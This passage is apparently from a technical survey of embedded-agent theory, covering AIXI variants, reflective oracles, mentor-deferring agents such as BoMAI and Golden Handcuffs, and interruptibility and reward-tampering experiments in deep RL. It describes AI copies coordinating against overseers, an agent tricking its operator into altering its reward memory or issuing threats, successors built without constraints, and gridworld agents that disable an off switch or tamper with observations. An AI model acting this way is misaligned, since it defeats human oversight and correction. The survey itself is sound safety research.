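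They concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the programs that stop and scale up the predictions of the rest. In the first example, this would remove the 5 per cent risk from the calculation, so the agent would value the risky action at 90 and choose it over the safe one.

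## Agents computed by their own environment

The agents in these models can lose their code or stop receiving percepts, but a computer outside the environment still computes their decisions. AIXI is even more separate from its environment, because nothing there can overwrite its fixed policy and choosing an action uses none of the environment's time or memory. Wyeth and Hutter mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player.

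Because of this separation, AIXI cannot represent some practical questions. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask whether people will give the agent new sensors or more efficient code, and whether its actions could change the computer it runs on. They also ask what process created the agent, and where the agent ends and the environment begins. AIXI's hypotheses only predict which percepts follow a sequence of actions, so they cannot describe a change in how AIXI chooses its actions. AIXItl and the Gödel machine have the same limitation, although designers could let outsiders propose new code to a Gödel machine along with a proof that it is better. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take very large risks if it does not recognize that something could alter its memory or its computer.

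### Moving the agent into the environment

Orseau and Ring start from two older definitions. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI has the highest score, but a machine that implemented it would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, defines the ideal agent as the best program for a given computer. The program runs for a fixed time at each step, such as 0.01 seconds, and the computer takes a default action if the program has not chosen one by then.

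Combining the two gives a self-modifying agent with limited resources. At each step, the program must output both an action and the program that will run next, within a fixed number of computation steps and bits of memory. No algorithm can determine which program is best in this sense, but the best program is computable because it must stay within these limits.

Orseau and Ring then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which determines what program runs next, as in their earlier study of survival. Observations no longer need a separate channel, because the environment can write them directly into the agent's memory. At this stage, an outside machine still runs the code.

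An environment that contains the agent's code can base rewards on that code. In the ordinary framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so two agents that always act alike earn the same rewards. When rewards can depend on code, there is for any agent an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-learning agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in every environment.

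In the final step, the environment also runs the code, so it determines how much computation the agent gets. The designers only have to limit the length of the initial program to $\tilde l$ bits, the most they are prepared to write. The best agent is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

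Here $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$, and $\rho$ is an estimate of how the world develops. The utility $u$ scores the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula selects the initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits with the highest expected total weighted utility, given predictions of what the world will turn each program into.

Unlike the AIXI equation, which maximizes at every step, this one maximizes only once, over the initial program, and then averages over what the world does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, although these programmers are also part of the world. The utility function is part of the definition and need not appear in the agent's code, so an agent that rewrites its goals does not change how it is scored.

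### The heart and the gliders

The main illustration uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits allows a square of 100 by 100. A pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the pattern persists and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

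The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. Suppose gliders destroy an unprotected heart with probability 0.01 per step, so that it lasts about 100 steps. A square that also contains machinery to detect and avoid gliders might reduce the probability to 0.001, so that its heart lasts about 1,000 steps. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear.

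An agent that computes the consequences of its actions also has to account for that computation, because computing changes the world. The definition avoids this circularity by scoring each initial program on what happens to it. The best program may or may not reason about itself.

The paper offers a definition and almost no theorems. Its one general result, proved in a single sentence, is that for any chosen agent there is an environment that gives it no reward. The best program's behavior depends on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring concede that people greatly lack insight into the universe they live in. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. This objection is serious for safety because, without assumptions about $\rho$ and $u$, nobody can derive whether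 the best program would keep its off switch working or attack the people who might use it.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Later proposals keep more of AIXI's structure and address the narrower problem that AIXI cannot consider a world containing another AIXI. Adding the missing agent to the hypotheses does not help. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe the two-player case in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If the second player adds the first player's best policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The first player then has to add this new policy, which may change the first player's best policy, and so on.

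Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this regress. They wanted a game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the environment. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the machine may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below $p$, but it may answer at random if the probability equals $p$.

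The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer randomly.

Some machines may never produce an output. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns output 1 a fixed but arbitrary probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The probabilities of the two outputs then sum to 1, so no missing probability is left to interpret as death or ignorance.

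An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions $a$ and $b$. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(V(a)-V(b))$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both are optimal.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include every machine with access to the oracle. The agent is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain copies of it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They write that its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the agent would treat its own self-improvement.

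### A grain of truth for every player

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually behave almost as in a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies positive probability. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. A small class with this property exists for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until step $t$ or until someone defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of this form, but this solution covers only one game.

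Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the grain of truth problem in 2016 for a class that contains all computable strategies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. For unknown games, they use Thompson sampling because Bayesian players may explore too little. They prove that there are limit-computable strategies for which, in any computable multiplayer game and for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1. The players need not know the rules or even that other players exist.

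Matching pennies shows how much the result depends on the oracle. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player would lose, but a Bayesian player randomizes only if both sides have exactly the same expected value. The oracle can create this tie by the way it fills in missing probability. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that players do not learn to predict each other if a small random real number shifts their rewards, because exact ties then have probability 0. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class of games does not allow such shifts. Their theorem therefore stands, but convergence to equilibrium in this game depends on an exact tie that tiny changes to the rewards would break.

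All players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and only some are limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, but suggest it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself avoids much of the difficulty.

### An agent that predicts its own behaviour

AIXI plans every future action. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced, instead predicts what it will do later. It has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. It then chooses

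$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected value of taking $a$ now and behaving as $\zeta$ predicts from then on. Each choice is a small improvement on the predicted behaviour. As the agent learns to predict these improvements, its estimates include them, and it can end up acting as if it had planned far ahead.

For example, suppose an agent can repeatedly choose between taking a small reward outside a maze and entering the maze, where three correct turns in a row earn 1 and any wrong turn earns nothing. The agent knows the maze but at first expects itself to turn at random, so it values entering at 1/8. If the reward outside is 0.1, the agent enters. At the first fork, it values the correct turn at 1/4 and the wrong one at 0, so it turns correctly, and it does the same at the other forks. After enough rounds, it expects to turn correctly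 and values entering at almost 1.

If the reward outside is 0.5, the agent never enters and never learns that it would have turned correctly. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which rules out such cases. The assumption limits the agent's loss, which is how much less value its predicted behaviour gets than the best behaviour would. Roughly, the loss must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent expects to take. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can be at most about 1 per cent larger. In the maze, the loss is 7/8 after entering and close to 0 after staying outside.

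Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior. Kim and Lee avoid the assumption by letting the agent act at random with a small probability. In the maze example, the agent would then sometimes enter and discover how well it does. They prove that this version of the agent is asymptotically ε-optimal if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth.

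The original proof also assumed that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its own policy, but it did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues, and separately Meulemans and colleagues, used reflective oracles to construct one. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. But Self-AIXI is only partly embedded, because it treats its policy and its environment as separate objects. What it learns about its own behaviour therefore gives it no information about other agents built the same way.

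### One prediction for actions and percepts

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to treat the whole history, actions included, as the output of one unknown program. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had long assumed that this idea fails, and that assumption motivated reflective AIXI, but nobody appears to have analysed the idea in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the joint mixture on an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. They proved that for some sequence of actions, the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts therefore shrinks to zero. If it gives the correct percept a probability of only 0.9 on 100 occasions, those occasions alone reduce the total to about 0.00003. AIXI's ordinary mixture cannot fail in this way, because the total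 probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below the copying environment's prior weight. If that weight is $2^{-10}$, the total is always at least about 0.001.

Scaling up the joint mixture's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 removes the failure. With this normalization, the mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Together, the two results show that in the copying environment, the unnormalized mixture learns that the wrong percept is unlikely but keeps giving noticeable probability to no percept at all. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a noticeable probability to dying in a world that only echoes its actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

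The negative result also does not prove that the agent fails. The harmful sequence of actions is incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose it as an adversary would because joint AIXI's own choices lie outside its class of hypotheses, which leaves few guarantees about them. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, and it may behave well in reasonable environments.

### Universes that contain similar agents

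Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with hypotheses that include the agent. Their agents consider possible "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and update a single mixture $\rho$ on both. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about the choices of others, as in evidential decision theory, where an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory, by contrast, counts only an action's effects.

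Causal and evidential reasoners choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma between similar agents. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects. An evidential reasoner that assigns probability $q$ to the other player making the same choice as itself expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting. It cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, as it is when the other player is an exact copy.

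A preference for simple universes makes such beliefs natural. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated programs of that length need about 2,000. The universal prior therefore gives far more weight to universes with copies. The resulting cooperation could harm people, since copies of an AI system could use the same reasoning to coordinate against an overseer without communicating.

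To make these predictions consistent, Meulemans and colleagues prove that another kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, exists. It answers questions about the predictions of $\rho$, a mixture over machines that can themselves consult the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign the probability that a machine runs forever to arbitrary outputs. But it requires all agents to share one prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, so Meulemans and colleagues develop both versions.

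Both versions let an agent predict itself and equally powerful agents within a single model of the world, but neither limits the agent to the computing power of a real machine. The convergence theorems also assume that the agent's decision procedure keeps choosing its actions, so they do not cover environments that rewrite the agent's code. Orseau and Ring's definition includes both limited computing power and changes to the agent's code, but it provides little detail on how an agent would handle them.

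Even where the convergence results apply, they allow almost any behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. They also prove that any set of deterministic policies forms such an equilibrium under some beliefs. They compare these beliefs to dogmatic priors and conclude that the agents need robust exploration to test and correct their beliefs.

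## Dangerous exploration and agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that tests its beliefs thoroughly enough also runs into every danger within its reach. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues proved this for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning their value always approaches the best achievable. Unless the world offers nearly perfect rewards, such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself.

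### Why an optimal explorer tries everything

By the theorem, every event E has probability 1 of either happening or becoming inaccessible. E is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan would cause E within a fixed number of steps with probability above some positive ε. The only condition on the true environment is the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value doesn't keep returning arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

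Suppose the plan is to jump off a roof, and the agent finds itself on the roof again and again but jumps only a few times and then never again. A second environment is identical except that one more jump brings a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes this jump, so it sees the same history and acts the same way in both environments. Whenever it is on the roof in the second environment, the best policy has a value of 1, and the value of the agent's policy is lower by at least a fixed amount. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which is a contradiction. The argument extends to a plan of several steps by adding one step at a time.

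So the agent jumps infinitely often. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero. It avoids destruction only if it stops getting onto roofs, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself.

The proof doesn't depend on what E is, so it also applies to events that harm other people. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem is slightly weaker and covers only situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the No Heaven Assumption fails.

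AIXI may avoid this outcome because it can stop exploring and so is not asymptotically optimal. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee holds beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn from a stretch of the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximizes expected reward. Because the amount it can learn is finite, the probability of handing over goes to zero, and Mentee's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

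Mentee was tested on a grid in which a fifth of the tiles held traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents.

A mentor needs less insight than a supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions. Few people would carry out a long and strange sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but a supervisor who watched an agent do so might not recognize the danger in time. However, Mentee is safe only when it explores, because the actions it takes to maximize reward can still lead to a disaster that its model fails to predict.

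### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), designed to have no reason to seek power outside its task. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards in it to 0. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, which is fixed before BoMAI can affect anything outside the room.

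A separate person, the mentor, takes over for some whole episodes, again with a probability $p_i$ proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would, and the proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the constant of proportionality, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator contains the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If both weights are $2^{-20}$, dividing by them multiplies the bound by about a trillion.

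In a causal diagram of this arrangement, no path leads from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. But BoMAI plans with a learned model, which may be wrong. Rewards are stored in computer memory, so BoMAI might learn a model in which its true reward is whatever the memory ends up containing. It could then try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the past as well as the correct one.

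Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use to favour the correct model. Each candidate model is a program that has only $\ell$ memory cells during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes, and its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$ for some $\beta$ below 1. The program must output each reward before the episode ends. If the reward depends on what happens after the door opens, the program has to simulate those outside events in its limited memory. A model in which the outside world stands still during the episode needs no memory for this simulation.

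A model is benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions cause. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the probability that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode after some point goes to 1. The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true environment's own model. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes very accurate, and for small $\beta$ it probably ends up using no more memory than the true environment's model, so it is probably benign.

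The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which replaced two earlier ones, according to the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence for it in ten simulated control tasks. Successful programs for larger tasks generally used wider neural networks, from 8 to 1,600 units. They acknowledge that this is weak support. The networks chose actions and did not have to model a world, and two tasks of equal size needed 400 and 1,600 units, so width partly reflects difficulty.

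A harsher memory penalty also loosens the bound on the mentor's involvement, an effect the limit does not show. If the true environment needs 100 memory cells and $\beta = 0.01$, its prior weight is at most about $10^{-200}$, which makes the bound meaningless. The theorem does not give a date by which BoMAI is safe.

BoMAI may also give the operator convincing but wrong answers, or threaten to cause damage outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This reply is reasonable if the operator recognizes the threat, but weaker if the operator unknowingly carries out harmful advice.

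### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent act in the open world but make it cautious. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a chosen share $s$ of its belief. It then picks the policy whose value in the worst of these models is highest:

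$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_s} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 per cent. The usual route is worth 0.7 in all three, while an untried shortcut is worth 0 in the second model and 1 in the others. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the shortcut at 0.94 and takes it. With $s = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, values the shortcut at 0 and takes the usual route.

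An agent like this would rarely explore, so it sometimes asks a mentor to choose its action. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15 per cent of the time when the mentor's apparent advantage is 0.3. It also asks whenever its best worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value approaches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate of convergence for either result.

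The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can detect within the time and memory limits of the agent's models. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment that matches the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is at most

$$\frac{1-s}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until E happens, $\mu_E$ fits the evidence exactly as well as the true environment $\mu$, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The chance that the weight of $\mu$ ever drops to $1/c$ of its initial value is at most $1/c$, so if $s$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ probably stays among the models the agent considers. While it does, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

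The result is attractive mainly because the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-30}$, then for a failure probability of 1 per cent the agent can ignore at most about nine trillionths of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, since this can make the true environment's weight much larger before the agent takes over.

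### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect by changing the range of rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also considers it possible to receive $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the highest value the agent can expect is −1 or less.

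With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2 per cent that all future rewards will be $-L$ is enough to trigger the handover, because the agent's value is then at most $1 - 1000\times0.002 = -1$. The expected number of such handovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

For a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of $2^{-100}$ on the true environment, this is about seven million steps, however long the agent runs.

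The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn. At step $t$, it starts a stretch of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each stretch lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The share of time under mentor control falls slowly to zero. With the same discount factor, it is still about 70 per cent around step one million and 26 per cent around step one billion.

In return, Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the expected number of the first $T$ steps at which the best mentor would do better than the agent by at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. This excludes mentors that the agent almost never selects. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost. The bound behind this rate is uninformative for several hundred billion steps with $L = 10$,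 and for at least $2\times10^{20}$ steps with $L = 999$.

For the safety theorem, let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E from the agent's history and latest action. There is a constant $C$ such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the optimizing part of the agent never causes E until a mentor has. The universal prior includes worlds that behave normally until a short program detects E and then give $-L$ forever. When E first happens, nothing in the past counts against these worlds, and their share of the agent's belief is at least about $2^{-K(E)}$. If $L$ is large enough, this share pulls the value of causing E down to −1 or less, and the optimizing part acts only when it has an option worth more than that.

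Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent is simpler than the pessimistic one and that its safety doesn't depend on the environment's complexity. But their agent is incomputable, while a pessimistic agent with time-limited models is computable but far too slow to be practical.

| | BoMAI | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem excludes | Plans that depend on influencing the outside world | Being first to cause an event its models can detect | Being first to cause a simply describable event |
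| Main assumption | Models with outside influence need more memory | The true environment is in the class and its rewards stay above a positive minimum | The true environment is in the mixture and its rewards are never negative |
| When safety holds | After some unknown episode, with high probability | From the start, with high probability | From the start, with certainty |
| Rate of learning | Bound on the mentor's involvement only | None | About $T^{2/3}$ steps worse than the best mentor |
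| Main cost | Work confined to one room and one episode | Almost no belief it can ignore | A huge $L$ and long mentor control |

### Is harm simple and unprecedented?

The Golden Handcuffs theorem protects only against harms that a short program can recognize. A short program can check whether valves 7 and 12 are both open, but nobody knows one that can detect from a conversation that a person has come to believe something false. With $L = 999$, the theorem covers only harms whose descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, even if the constant $C$ is negligible. Covering a 200-bit description, about 25 characters of text, requires an $L$ of at least $1.6\times10^{60}$, which raises the bound on safety handovers to about $10^{64}$ steps.

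An agent may still be unable to cause a complicated harm if doing so requires a simple first step that no mentor has taken, such as opening a network connection. This is probably the best argument for the approach, but it depends on how much the mentors have done. If they use the network every day, that barrier is gone, and the harm may then require only a complicated sequence of ordinary actions.

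Many harmless events are also simple and unprecedented. For example, reaching step one million is such an event, so with a large enough $L$ the agent hands over control at that step even if nothing unusual is happening. More seriously, if a short program can recognize some superhuman result that no mentor can achieve, the agent will not achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if someone can verify their safety.

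The pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor at familiar tasks. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent takes the better action more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

### When the mentor makes a mistake

Both theorems about unprecedented events allow the mentor to cause the event. With Golden Handcuffs, random exploration never ends, and the number of steps under mentor control grows without limit. A mentor with any fixed chance of causing a disaster at each of these steps will therefore eventually cause one with probability 1. Adding mentors helps the agent's performance but not its safety, because one careless mentor is enough to set the precedent.

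A single mistake does not necessarily remove the protection. The optimizing part can cause E for the $n$th time only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1) > \frac{L}{2^{K(E)+C}}$$

If $L$ is a thousand times the required minimum, E must already have happened 36 times. The agent treats each repetition as a little less novel than the last.

A mentor can also take the last step toward a disaster after the agent has taken the earlier ones. In the coin example, the disaster could be that an observer of the actions becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause this, but Cohen and Hutter show that with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1. Their safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take the last step itself. Together, the two results mean that the mentor usually takes it, with an ordinary toss after the agent's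 actions have made the observer almost 99 per cent sure.

Ebtekar and Cohen recognize that mentors take over in situations they did not create, and say that researchers must study whether mentors can stay safe in them. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its constraints. A mentor could then switch off the original agent but would have no control over the successor.

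## Whether the results reached trained deep networks

The agents in these theorems are incomputable, far too slow to run, or small enough to keep a table of every state. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a large set of shared numerical weights. A result about the idealized agents can carry over to a network in three ways. Occasionally the theorem still holds because its proof doesn't depend on the idealization that fails. More often the proof no longer applies, but the mechanism behind it still works in experiments. In other cases researchers borrow only the vocabulary, as when they measure "shutdown resistance" in a language model although no theorem predicts the result.

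### Assumptions that deep training breaks

The proof that interruptions don't bias Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for the value of each action in each state. When an operator forces a robot to stop, only the entry for stopping in that state changes. In a deep network, the same weights produce the values of different actions, so an update after a forced stop can also change the value of the action the robot would have chosen.

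The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A language model's state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are more than $10^{1100}$ possible texts of 256 tokens, so training visits almost none of them. Langlois and Everitt point out that the requirement can be hard to meet even with a small table. It applies to the action carried out after any override, so an agent that explores at random may never try an action that its supervisor always blocks.

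Language models mostly don't learn by Q-learning anyway. Their developers usually train them with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the network takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, and changes its weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $a$ more likely, and the reward and the step size $\alpha$ determine how far the weights move. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) classifies both policy gradients and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps.

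### Interruptions in small networks

Leike and colleagues tested two deep learning algorithms on tasks set in grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. One task was the off-switch task that Langlois and Everitt later reused. Half the time, an interruption stops the agent on its way to the goal and holds it in place until the episode ends, unless the agent has first made a detour to a button that disables the interruption. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step takes away 1, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. An interrupted run therefore scores about −100, so the agent scores much higher on average if it takes the detour.

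A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's result for tabular Q-learning would suggest. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, and the mechanism worked here only after two adjustments. The researchers changed the program slightly so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed. They also turned off multi-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow that adds up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky in another grid, which means it was taking changes to its later actions into account. A developer who left the usual setting on could therefore lose interruptibility without noticing.

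These networks had two layers of 100 units, which was very small even for 2017. Training was still unreliable enough that Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs. In a grid where the agent was supposed to water tomatoes, both algorithms learned to modify their own observations instead, as Ring and Orseau had predicted a reward-seeking agent would do if it had a delusion box.

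Richard Möhn got a less clear result with cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position varies continuously, so no table can list every state. Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa with and without interruptions. An interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Interruptions shifted the cart's average position from −0.056 to −0.116 for Sarsa and from −0.074 to −0.160 for Q-learning.

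Sarsa's smaller shift doesn't contradict the theorem about Q-learning, which doesn't apply here because ending an episode is different from overriding an action. Both shifts are also small next to the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.49. Möhn had concluded from an earlier version of the experiment that interruptions noticeably influence both algorithms. After correcting flaws in the method and collecting ten times as much data, Möhn reported having more questions than answers.

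### Decoupled approval

The theorems on corrupted reward support getting feedback about a state from somewhere else, so that corruption in that state can't distort the feedback about it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method for deep networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks a supervisor how good the second, $k$, would be. It then updates its policy using only the supervisor's answer. That answer should reflect the long-run consequences of $k$, so the agent doesn't have to plan ahead.

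Suppose a supervisor gives working an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever the feedback device shows. An ordinary agent sees 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent might currently choose each action half the time. When it asks about working, it sees 1 or 11, depending on which action it took, for an average of 6. When it asks about tampering, it sees 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Working still averages 1 more than tampering, the same difference as in the supervisor's approvals.

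The general proof takes a few lines. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The second factor of this product is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. This leaves the update the agent would have made without corruption.

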